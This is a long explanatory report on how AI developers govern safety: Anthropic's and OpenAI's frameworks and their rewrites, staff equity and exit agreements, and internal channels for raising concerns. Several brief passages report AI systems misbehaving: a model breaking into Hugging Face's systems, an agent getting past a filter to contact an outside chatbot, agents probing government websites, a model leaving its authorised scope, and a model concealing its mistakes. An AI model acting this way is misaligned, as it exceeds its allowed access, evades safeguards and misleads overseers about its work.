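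Anthropic had promised that models with certain dangerous abilities would have a level of security called ASL-3. In May 2025, the same month it first put ASL-3 into effect, it excluded sophisticated insiders, such as employees with unusual skill or access, from the attackers the standard covers. Previously it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people misusing a model, and that the few employees able to steal one hardly changed the risk. That may be right, but the argument is less convincing because Anthropic made it when it was about to be held to the standard.

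The rewrite of February 2026 went much further. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the general promise to pause with two lists: what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do, and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry list alone. It gave three reasons:

- Capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but even a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high.
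- Governments had moved slowly, and politicians were giving priority to growth and competition.
- One company might find it impossible to meet the strictest requirements. A report by the research organisation RAND described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

Anthropic wrote that it could have defined the higher levels to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. It instead chose to restructure the policy openly before its models reached those levels, though they were already getting close. Two weeks earlier, the company had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold for automated research, but admitted that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out with confidence.

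Later changes both strengthened and weakened oversight. The Trust gained its new powers in April, and in July Anthropic promised to disclose each redaction in its public reports. But the July version also reduced the number of employees who must see the full text of a Risk Report, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200, so fewer colleagues can now notice when the public version leaves out something important. Anthropic said that some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

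Since April 2025, OpenAI has allowed itself to adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the release and conclude that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. AI News summarised this last condition as staying more protective than the industry norm. OpenAI's leadership judges whether the conditions are met.

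### The argument over flexibility

Both companies' arguments depend heavily on what their rivals do. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace of development. The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research and influence the others. A promise to pause regardless of what rivals do could therefore leave the public worse off.

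Every developer can make this argument, and if they all act on it, none of them stops. Anthropic responds by making its promise conditional. It will delay if it has developed, or is about to develop, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon do so. It will also delay to match competitors if there is strong evidence that all those with such models can show that they have contained the risk. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition holds. An evaluator who wanted the company to wait would in effect have to show where its rivals stood, so the burden of proof would be on the person asking for caution, as it was at Boeing and NASA.

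Better information can also justify changing a commitment, regardless of what rivals do. The first policy was written when language models were mainly chat programs. If a rule turns out to require the wrong measurement, following it wastes the time of the few people able to make the right one.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the February rewrite in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He noted that Anthropic could always revise its policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might drop key commitments if rivals did not make similar ones. He admitted that people could easily have thought the company was binding itself to keep its commitments. Some employees presumably thought so too, and took their jobs partly for that reason.

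Critics consider this the central problem. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, listed the rewrite among the decisions that made him doubt Anthropic. He said the company had abandoned its commitment to slow or stop on its own when it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Amodei replied by listing sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, such as delaying its Mythos model and filtering biological content aggressively. Zvi, the blogger who reported the exchange in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepted that these were large sacrifices but thought that other considerations had forced some of them.

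Amodei's list shows that the people in charge have sometimes put safety ahead of revenue. Calvin's concern is what would keep the company doing so if those people changed their minds or lost their jobs. An employee can take some comfort from the past decisions, but in a dispute with her manager she needs something that binds whoever is in charge.

An evaluator has some protection even under a policy that management can amend. If her manager wants a higher threshold, she can insist that he persuade the chief executive to propose one and the board to approve it, and the company would then have to publish the change. Most managers would rather not try this, and it is easier to interpret the existing rule generously, which needs no vote and may leave no public trace. At Anthropic the officer has the authority to interpret the policy, so a precise threshold protects an evaluator better than a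 promise never to amend the policy.

California's SB 53 helps an employee at Anthropic less than it might seem to, because the company complies with it through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Calvin complained that this document has no binding provisions on models the company uses only internally. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) also published a separate document explaining how its practices match legal requirements, and kept the Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond them. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi objects that Anthropic has shown it will write one framework for the law and another "for real". An employee's company may therefore have put the promise she cares about most outside what the law covers.

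Zvi quotes Amodei as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". In November 2026 Amodei proposed legislation that would let regulators block the training or release of models they judged too dangerous.

### Computing power and closed teams

The critics' best-known example is a pledge that no safety framework covered. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over the next four years. In May 2024 the team's two leaders left and OpenAI dissolved the team. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly refused its requests for computing power.

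OpenAI had not made clear whether the team would get a fifth of the computing power every year or a fifth in total over four years. Under either reading, nobody outside management had the job of checking whether the team received its share. The researchers had to ask for it from the same executives who allocated computing power to products.

In October 2024 OpenAI also disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how well the company and the world were prepared for very capable AI. In February 2026 it disbanded its Mission Alignment team, which had promoted the company's mission to staff and the public. OpenAI moved members to other work and described the second closure as a routine reorganisation.

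In the most recent case, the Financial Times reported in August 2026 that in July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

A developer can close a safety team without breaking a promise, and safety researchers who work alongside product engineers may catch problems earlier than a separate group would. The effect of the closure depends on who takes over the team's work and who manages them. Evaluators who start reporting to the head of a product are in much the same position as Boeing's representatives.

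OpenAI has meanwhile spent a lot on other safety measures. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company's new monitoring of models adds a computing overhead of about 20%. This suggests that OpenAI will spend heavily on safety when it sees an immediate danger, but a team studying future systems finds it harder to show one.

### When the companies stopped

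In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 7 August OpenAI paused internal work on Astra, another model, because it might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. On 18 August the company disclosed that it had also paused some of its reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI also announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework.

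Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, said that staff whose work failed the new security requirements had to wait for "as long as it takes to get there" (Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*). This reversed the usual burden of proof by requiring the people who wanted to continue to show that their work was safe. OpenAI also began requiring monitoring for advanced models that use external tools, with alerts within 30 minutes of worrying activity (Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*).

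OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. The company had acted on a suspicion three weeks before it was confident, as a cautious reading of the framework would require. It began releasing the model, with restrictions, two days after the announcement.

OpenAI stopped work again later that month, after an agent in a training run got past a filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that the company paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably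 stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

The shelved release is the strongest evidence in the companies' favor. OpenAI gave up a planned product because of an internal test result, which is how a safety framework is supposed to work. The pauses are more ambiguous because they followed incidents that had embarrassed the company or could have led to legal trouble. None of these events shows whether executives would accept an evaluator's warning before anything had gone wrong.

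Anthropic's decision in November is closer to that situation. The company postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that six weeks was substantial when leading American developers are often only a few months apart. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) instead described the decision as a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

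Anthropic's chief executive presents the company's measures as voluntary in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The company deserves credit for taking them without being forced to. But if a delay depends on the chief executive's judgement, an evaluator who later thinks another is needed has nothing to cite.

### Scores and a new accord

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on matters such as outside testing and protecting model weights from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues used a detailed rubric to score how well the companies had kept them, based on evidence the companies had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. For protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

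The method rewards disclosure, so a company with excellent but secret security would score zero, and one that publishes good reports can score well however it makes decisions internally. The scores therefore measure how much of a promise outsiders can check. That is useful to the public, but less useful to an employee who wants to know whether her managers will keep the promise.

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the French non-profit SaferAI scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and who is responsible for each. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. The frameworks commonly lacked numerical limits on acceptable risk and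 clear conditions for pausing development. SaferAI's researchers chose the criteria, and AI developers might reasonably object that nuclear engineers have had decades longer to learn their risks. The scores also predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, although Trump called it morally binding.

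If the companies comply, the board committee could make the most difference at those that have not published who can overrule a launch decision. The audits will be less useful if each company chooses and pays its own auditors, because those auditors will have the same reason to be lenient as the ones Gujarat's factories used to hire.

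## How do pay and contract terms tie staff to the company?

Staff at AI developers receive much of their pay in shares. They lose some of those shares if they leave too soon, and while the company is unlisted they may need its cooperation to sell the rest, even years after leaving. Until 2024, OpenAI also threatened to cancel shares that departing employees had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the threat after one employee refused to sign, but how much money staff at OpenAI and Anthropic make still depends heavily on their company's success.

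### Vesting and tender offers

A company typically grants a new employee shares or share-like units, which she earns in portions over about four years. The part she has earned is her vested equity, and if she resigns she loses the rest. Many companies also set a "cliff", an initial period during which nothing vests.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning publicly that AI could kill everyone. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, first reported that he had given up his equity to leave. He had been there four months, and shares start to vest after six, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Coxon said he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. He still owned stock from his previous job at OpenAI, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat*, but he wanted both companies to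 slow down, so that stock probably gave him a reason to keep quiet.

The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had abolished its vesting cliff, which it had already cut from a year to six months. New employees who dislike what they see there can now leave early and keep whatever equity has vested.

Shares in an unlisted company have no public market, and staff contracts usually forbid selling them without the company's consent, even though vested equity ought to belong to employees whatever they do next. Most staff therefore wait for a tender offer, in which the company, or investors it has chosen, buys their shares at a set price. 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial site, describes these offers as the main way to cash out before a listing, though some staff also find buyers privately.

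The company decides when to hold a tender offer, who may take part and how much each person may sell, so a former employee who has criticised it has no guarantee of being invited. In June 2024 CNBC reported that OpenAI had let current employees sell up to $10 million of equity while capping some former employees at $2 million. OpenAI then promised both groups the same terms.

### The price of a small risk

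Suppose the evaluator from the earlier sections resigns over a launch and wants to criticise it in public. Her family has $2 million, of which $1.7 million is vested equity that the company claims it can cancel. She thinks there is a 10% chance that it would cancel the equity if she spoke out.

The simplest way to value this risk is to multiply the loss by its probability, which gives 0.10 × $1.7 million = $170,000. But losing $1.7 million would hurt her far more than ten times as much as losing $170,000, because it would leave her family with only $300,000. Economists often allow for this by assuming that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth, so that every halving of a fortune hurts equally. On that assumption, the risk leaves her as badly off as having a certain sum of

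$2,000,000^{0.9} × $300,000^{0.1} ≈ $1,654,000.

She would therefore pay about $346,000 to avoid the risk, twice the simple estimate. A colleague with the same $1.7 million at stake but $20 million in total would pay about $177,000.

Even if the evaluator put the chance at 1%, she would pay nearly $38,000 to eliminate it. A company can therefore discourage criticism with a threat that it never carries out. The calculation leaves out legal fees and damage to her career, which give her more reason to stay silent, and her conscience, which may push her to speak. It also leaves out the benefit of a warning, which would go mostly to strangers and only if somebody acted on it.

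### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 after two years on its governance and safety teams, having lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. OpenAI asked him to sign an exit agreement with a non-disparagement clause, which would have forbidden him to criticise the company. He refused because he wanted to remain free to do so, though he was not yet sure what he would say. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million, about 85% of his family's net worth.

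Kokotajlo revealed this on 11 May in a comment on LessWrong, an online forum. Six days later Kelsey Piper of Vox published the terms. They banned criticism of OpenAI for life and barred people who signed from mentioning that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who later broke the terms, risked losing vested equity. In two cases that Vox examined, people had seven days to sign before the documents expired, which left little time to find a lawyer. OpenAI seems to have used such terms since 2017. The secrecy clause helps explain why outsiders heard nothing about them for seven years.

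The day after Piper's article, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. He apologised and said he had not known about the provision. Vox then reported that he had signed company documents containing it. He may not have read every clause, but if so, OpenAI had put this pressure on departing staff for years without its chief executive noticing.

OpenAI confirmed in a memo that it would not cancel vested units, whether or not people had signed its standard exit agreement, so Kokotajlo kept his. It also promised to remove the non-disparagement clause from that agreement, and it released former staff from the clause unless the company had also promised not to disparage them. A LessWrong post claims that the old terms bound more than 500 people, and AIWI counts only five who have publicly confirmed their release. The others may not have wanted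 to discuss it. The release left confidentiality duties in place, which Kokotajlo had accepted when he joined. A former evaluator could now call a launch reckless, but those duties would still stop her from publishing a test result.

Kokotajlo helped organise the "Right to Warn" letter that June. In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that the company's agreements illegally discouraged staff from reporting to regulators. Five senators wrote to Altman the same month, asking him to confirm that OpenAI had removed terms that could penalise people for raising concerns. He replied publicly in August that the company had voided those terms in May and had never used its right to cancel equity. Neither the SEC nor OpenAI has disclosed whether the complaint led to any action.

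Anthropic also had non-disparagement terms in its standard severance agreements. After people on LessWrong began discussing them in July 2024, co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had been removing them since 1 June. He said that people who had signed were free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the old agreements against anyone who raised safety concerns. A severance agreement normally offers extra money for signing, which puts less pressure on a departing employee than a threat to take away what she has already earned, but can still persuade her to stay silent.

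Other developers have disclosed less. In January 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, scored companies on whether they had publicly said that their secrecy and non-disparagement agreements cannot block safety-related whistleblowing. AIWI reports that Anthropic scored 10 out of 10, OpenAI and Google 7, and Meta and xAI zero. A company that scored zero has published no such assurance, but its contracts aren't necessarily harsh.

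### The staff letter of November 2023

Six months before Piper's article, most of OpenAI's staff had threatened to leave. The board dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. The following Monday, employees published a letter saying they might move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. About 500 employees signed at first, and soon more than 700 had, out of a staff of about 770. Altman returned within days.

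Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* gives money as one reason, because employees' equity would be worth millions if OpenAI succeeded commercially. The timing supports this. When Altman was dismissed, the investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value early that year. His dismissal put the sale in doubt, and it went ahead after he returned.

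Money explains less well why newer recruits signed. Altman had said in January 2023 that OpenAI had 375 employees, so about half of the November staff had been there less than a year and had little or nothing to sell. They had unvested units, though, which would lose most of their value if the company collapsed. Microsoft had offered everyone a job, and its chief technology officer had promised to match their pay, so threatening to leave was less risky than it seemed.

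Staff also had good reason to distrust the board. The board said Altman had not been consistently candid with it but gave staff no examples. According to the letter, the directors had told OpenAI's leaders that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. Even an employee with no shares might have wanted the board to resign. Many employees were also loyal to one another and to Altman, and they posted on social media that OpenAI was nothing without its people.

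Some employees may have felt they had little choice about signing. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, later said that staff believed the company would collapse unless he returned, and that they were afraid to oppose him. Once most of their colleagues had signed, those who hadn't stood out, and adding a name carried little risk.

All these motives favoured signing, so the number of signatures doesn't show which of them led staff to sign. A list of what each person owned might help, but nobody has published one. A law firm that investigated for OpenAI concluded in 2024 that the board had not acted because of concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products, so the staff were not choosing money over a safety warning. Still, almost nobody on the staff had a financial reason to side with the directors, and a future board that blocked a launch on safety grounds would face employees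 in the same position.

### Share options and accounting fraud

Studies of accounting fraud offer some evidence on whether equity keeps employees quiet. In *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (2016), Andrew Call, Simi Kedia and Shivaram Rajgopal studied share options granted to ordinary staff at American companies accused of misstating their accounts. An option is a right to buy a share later at a fixed price, so bad news hurts its owner more than it hurts a shareholder. If the fixed price is $10 and the share trades at $12, using the option makes $2. If the share then falls by a fifth, to $9.60, the shareholder loses a fifth of her money, but using the option no longer makes any profit.

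The researchers compared companies accused of misreporting their accounts with similar companies that faced no accusation, and with the same companies in years when their accounts were not in question. The accused companies granted ordinary staff more stock options during the years of misreporting. Among the accused companies, those that granted more options were less likely to face allegations from whistleblowers.

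This fits the idea that managers use options to buy silence, or at least benefit from the silence that options encourage. But companies do not grant options at random. A company whose false accounts have pushed up its share price may be especially inclined to pay people in options, and staff at a company that seems to be thriving may have fewer suspicions to report. The sample also includes only frauds that came to light, and it would not show concerns that employees raised privately with their bosses.

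The findings probably apply only loosely to AI developers. Falsifying accounts is illegal, so an employee who reports it can point to a rule. An evaluator who thinks a launch is too risky may have only her own judgement to offer, so she can more easily justify staying silent, even if she holds no stock options.

### The 2026 listings

Anthropic (2026) filed for a stock market listing on 26 October, and its shares began trading on 19 November at an offer price of $83, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth…* (Fore, 2026) reports an estimate that the company's 5,300 employees held $232 billion between them, or about $44 million each. Early recruits pull that average up. Antena 3's *Aproape toți angajații Anthropic sunt acum milionari*, relaying a CNN report, cites Hill, a firm that tracks private companies' shares, which estimated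 that about 600 employees held more than $100 million and 96% held more than $1 million. These estimates are rough because Anthropic has not disclosed individual holdings, and they ignore tax.

The shares have since fallen. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, put the company's market value at $1.76 trillion after the first day and closer to $1 trillion by 28 November. At $1 trillion, the average stake would be worth about $29 million.

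A listing gradually ends the company's control over who may sell shares. Employees other than the founders could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and may sell another 35% after Anthropic publishes its first quarterly results, early in 2027. After that, most must use a trading plan that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. American rules require at least 30 days between making a plan and selling under it, and Anthropic requires many employees to wait 60. The staged schedule for early sales also covers former employees, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*.

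An evaluator at Anthropic therefore can't sell her shares one day and criticise the company the next. If she used a plan to arrange a sale two months before a worrying test, nobody can reasonably accuse her of trading on the result, but she remains exposed to the share price. If she had an average stake and sold the permitted 10%, she would still hold about $26 million at the lower valuation. News of a delayed launch could easily move the price by 1%, and a fall of that size would cost her $260,000. That is more than the simple expected loss in the earlier example, even though nobody has threatened her.

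OpenAI is still unlisted. Altman ruled out a listing in 2026 because of concerns about AI safety, according to CoinGape's *ONDO Price Jumps as Ondo Finance Unveils Exclusive OpenAI Pre-IPO Offering*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thinks it will be ready to list in 2027 (The Standard's *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027*). The delay leaves staff dependent on share sales that the company runs. These have grown from $1.5 billion in 2024 to $6.6 billion in October 2025 and about $7 billion in the latest sale, which 金融界 reported in August 2026. In the latest sale, OpenAI itself bought the shares from current and former employees.

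### Giving the money away

Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to donate 80% of their equity, and the company has reserved about 934 million shares to match employees' donations, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Those shares would be worth about $78 billion at the offer price. Anthropic offered to match some early recruits' donations three to one, on up to half of their equity. OpenAI began letting staff donate equity to charity in late 2025.

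An employee who has given away half her shares has less to lose personally if the price falls. But she may care deeply about the causes she supports, and with a three-for-one match, every dollar she gives in shares brings them four. If the charities have not yet sold the shares, a warning that halves the price also halves the value of the gift. Donating therefore weakens personal gain as a motive for silence more than it weakens the tie to the company's success, particularly for people who joined to do good.

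Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also describes a class of stock for non-founder employees that carries votes on a few matters but no economic rights. The founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder business, so the employees' votes can offset the founders' only slightly, if at all.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has reportedly worried that large sums of money could make it harder to keep staff who are committed to the mission. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, reports that the company asks candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero. In the Free Press Journal's version (*Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires*), the stock falls because Anthropic has abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons. One anonymous candidate claimed to have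 said they would not be happy. Most applicants can guess what the interviewer wants to hear, so the question probably reveals little about what they would do with real money at stake.

### Does wealth free people to speak?

An employee who has already sold enough shares to live on, like the colleague with $20 million in the earlier example, has less to fear from her employer. Many people are now in that position, since OpenAI and Anthropic staff had cashed out US$14 billion by June 2026, according to Wilson's *AI liquidity* (2026). NDTV reports that most of the researchers who left large AI companies with warnings before Coxon had stayed for years and sold their stock first. On this view, tender offers and listings should produce more critics.

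Some people have spoken up without leaving. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that after Coxon resigned, two senior Anthropic researchers, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly confirmed some of what he had said. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Both presumably had a lot of equity. But they were hardly contradicting their employer, since Anthropic warned investors of existential risks in the prospectus it filed that October. An evaluator who disputed a particular launch would be taking a bigger risk.

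Staff do not always take the chance to reduce their dependence on the company. In an earlier sale in 2026, Anthropic employees sold less than the $5 billion to $6 billion of shares that investors reportedly wanted, perhaps because they expected a better price after the listing. Andrew Benson, who runs Hill, told CNN that people had stayed at Anthropic because they knew how much they would give up by leaving. An employee who waits until she is rich before speaking out may first spend years approving launches and persuading herself that each was reasonable, as Moore and colleagues suggested auditors do.

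By Anthropic's next selling window, early in 2027, most employees will have been able to sell up to 45% of their shares. If fear of losing money has been keeping them quiet, more of them should then begin to criticise the company. This is a rough test, and departures will be hard to interpret because some of those who leave will only be retiring early.

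## How do AI developers' internal channels for raising concerns work?

An employee who suspects that her company has broken a safety commitment can usually report it, anonymously or by name, to a compliance team or a senior executive. Anthropic and OpenAI have published their procedures. At either company, the report may go to someone who helped make the decision in question, and neither company publishes how many reports it receives or what it does about them.

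Suppose the evaluator from the earlier sections reads the draft safety report on a new model ten days before launch. The company's framework requires a full set of tests of whether the model can help with biological weapons. The draft instead gives the previous model's results, with a note that the two models are similar enough for those results to apply. She believes her colleagues skipped a required test, while her manager believes they sensibly chose not to repeat one.

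### Reporting the missing test at Anthropic

Anthropic has a procedure for suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), called the *RSP Noncompliance Reporting and Anti-Retaliation Policy*. The company revised it in February 2026 and published the new version on 24 March.

The evaluator would probably start by raising the missing test with her manager or a colleague. One Anthropic employee has written that in practice they would just post such a concern in a suitable internal chat channel. Under the policy, an informal talk does not start an investigation, so she can ask about the test without accusing anyone, and she may learn that it is planned for next week. But she could leave the conversation thinking she had reported the problem when, formally, she had not.

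An employee who wants an investigation must make a formal report by email or through an anonymous hotline. The compliance team sorts the reports. The Responsible Scaling Officer then investigates, unless the employee has named another leader to do it.

The officer also approves launches and interprets the policy. If the officer agreed to reuse the old results, they would be investigating their own decision. Even if someone else made that choice, the officer would already have approved a launch that depended on whether the framework required a new test, and would then have to decide that question. An honest officer could find it as hard to admit an earlier mistake as the auditors in Moore and colleagues' example.

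Anthropic could defend the arrangement as practical because the officer understands the tests and can delay the launch the same day, while a compliance lawyer might need weeks to learn whether the old results still apply. The evaluator can also avoid the officer by naming someone else. But she may not know who agreed to reuse the results, and any leader senior enough to investigate probably works closely with the officer.

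The first published version, from December 2025, gave the evaluator less choice than the February version, which lets her name another leader. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), reports went to the officer, who was then Jared Kaplan, and reports about the officer's behaviour went to Anthropic's president. The president, Daniela Amodei, is the sister of the chief executive, who shares responsibility with the officer for the biggest safety decisions. The evaluator might also have struggled to show that her report was about the officer's behaviour, because she was only questioning a technical judgement.

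Anthropic's board receives quarterly updates on the reports. If the updates come every 91 days, the chance that one falls in the ten days before the launch is about one in nine. Unless somebody tells the directors sooner, they will probably learn about the missing test after the model is on sale. The updates could still help them notice a pattern, such as a third skipped test in a year.

The policy also protects employees who refuse work they believe would breach the RSP. If the evaluator's manager asks her to copy the old results into the final report, she can decline, and Anthropic promises not to penalise her, though the manager can still ask a colleague to do it.

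However, her report has to be about the RSP. AIWI noted in December that Anthropic handled other misconduct, including other violations of law, under policies it had not published. Anthropic also has a separate framework for its legal obligations, so the evaluator must work out which document required the test to know which procedure applies. AIWI thought that outside research partners and organisations that evaluate Anthropic's models could apparently also use the RSP channel, but wanted to confirm this.

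### The same report at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* of 12 January (OpenAI, 2026) separates misconduct from "AI safety concerns" and handles them differently, so someone with a complaint would first have to decide which kind it is. The policy covers contractors and interns as well as employees.

The missing test could count as either a safety concern or misconduct. OpenAI lists failure to follow its Preparedness Framework and gaps in launch processes as examples of safety concerns. But it counts an intentional breach of its own AI safety policies as misconduct, along with any breach of AI safety law, intentional or not. Unless leaving out the test broke a law, the right category therefore depends on whether the evaluator's colleagues meant to breach policy. She can't know that, and an investigation would be the normal way to find out.

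An OpenAI employee can report misconduct to their manager, among others. If OpenAI treats the report as an allegation of misconduct, it aims to acknowledge it within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest before assigning an investigator, who collects documents, interviews the people involved and tries to establish whether anyone broke a rule. The investigator then discusses the outcome with the appropriate manager. OpenAI promises the employee an update within 30 days unless there are extenuating circumstances, and it may tell the board's Audit Committee if the allegation is serious.

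If OpenAI treats the missing test as a safety concern, the compliance team and subject specialists check whether the right people made the decision and had enough information. The reviewers may conclude that both were the case, or pass the matter to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI states that this is not a formal investigation. It sets no deadline for the review and promises only to tell the evaluator when the review is over.

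If the reviewers find that the Safety Advisory Group knew about the old results and agreed to use them, then the right people made an informed decision. The review could end there without anyone ruling on whether the Preparedness Framework required a new test.

OpenAI has a reasonable argument for this lighter procedure. Well-informed people often disagree about safety, and treating every disagreement as an accusation could make colleagues defensive. OpenAI prefers staff to raise safety concerns in their ordinary work, because resolving them takes a lot of context. The argument works well for a question such as whether a filter is strong enough, but less well for a missing test, because an investigator can find out whether somebody ran the test and what the framework required.

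The choice of category also affects what the evaluator can refuse to do. OpenAI bans retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith, but its protection for people who refuse to take part mentions only misconduct. If the missing test counts only as a safety concern, she may not be protected for declining to put her name on the report.

OpenAI's broad definition of retaliation includes isolating someone, which is close to what many of the employees Milliken and colleagues interviewed feared. The definition excludes "honest feedback or performance management". A company has to be able to criticise the work of someone who has made a report, but a manager who wanted to punish the evaluator could do so in her next appraisal, and the evaluator would have to show that the appraisal was dishonest.

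An OpenAI employee may go to an outside authority without telling the company first. But OpenAI (2026) said when announcing the policy that staff must keep trade secrets confidential except in legally protected disclosures.

OpenAI later added a separate channel for reporting unexpected or worrying model behaviour. It published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September 2026, along with six such reports. Any employee can flag an incident for the safety and alignment teams to assess, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, but it has no fixed timetable for complex ones.

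The new channel wouldn't help the evaluator with her complaint about the missing test, because it concerns people rather than a model. If she caught a model concealing its mistakes, as in one of the six reports, the public could hear about it within weeks. Neither company promises to publish anything about reports of skipped tests.

The two main policies compare as follows:

| | Anthropic (February 2026) | OpenAI (January 2026) |
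|---|---|---|
| What an employee can report | Suspected breaches of the RSP; other policies cover the rest | Misconduct and AI safety concerns |
| How to report | Email or anonymous hotline | Several routes for misconduct, including managers; normal discussion, the compliance team or an anonymous line for safety |
| What does not start a formal investigation | An informal talk | A safety concern that does not amount to misconduct |
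| Who examines the report | Compliance team sorts it; Responsible Scaling Officer or another named leader investigates | An investigation team for misconduct; compliance team and specialists for safety |
| **Could the complaint be about their own decisions?** | **Yes: the officer approves launches and interprets the RSP** | **Yes, if a safety concern goes to senior leaders or the Safety Advisory Group, who approve launches or advise on them** |
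| What the board hears | Quarterly updates | Serious misconduct may go to the Audit Committee, and safety concerns to the Safety and Security Committee |
| Protection for refusing work | Work the employee believes would breach the RSP | Taking part in misconduct |

Anthropic's policy is simpler for an evaluator who wants to report a missing test, and its protection for refusal is clearer. OpenAI's policy covers more kinds of concern and keeps the first review away from the people who approve launches. OpenAI's board committee could also help her more than Anthropic's quarterly updates, because the committee can stop a release, but the compliance team decides whether her concern reaches it.

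### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI set up its anonymous line in April 2024, a month before the public learned about its exit agreements. In October it became the first leading AI developer to publish its reporting policy. In that three-page version, OpenAI (2024) referred complaints about business decisions, including launches, to the teams responsible for them. An evaluator's report that a test had been left out could therefore have gone back to the people who left it out. The 2026 version is a clear improvement because it sends such a concern to the compliance team if the evaluator escalates it.

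OpenAI also used to ask staff not to investigate concerns themselves, to avoid compromising the official investigation. An evaluator might have wondered whether she could look through the test logs before accusing anyone. The new version doesn't include that request.

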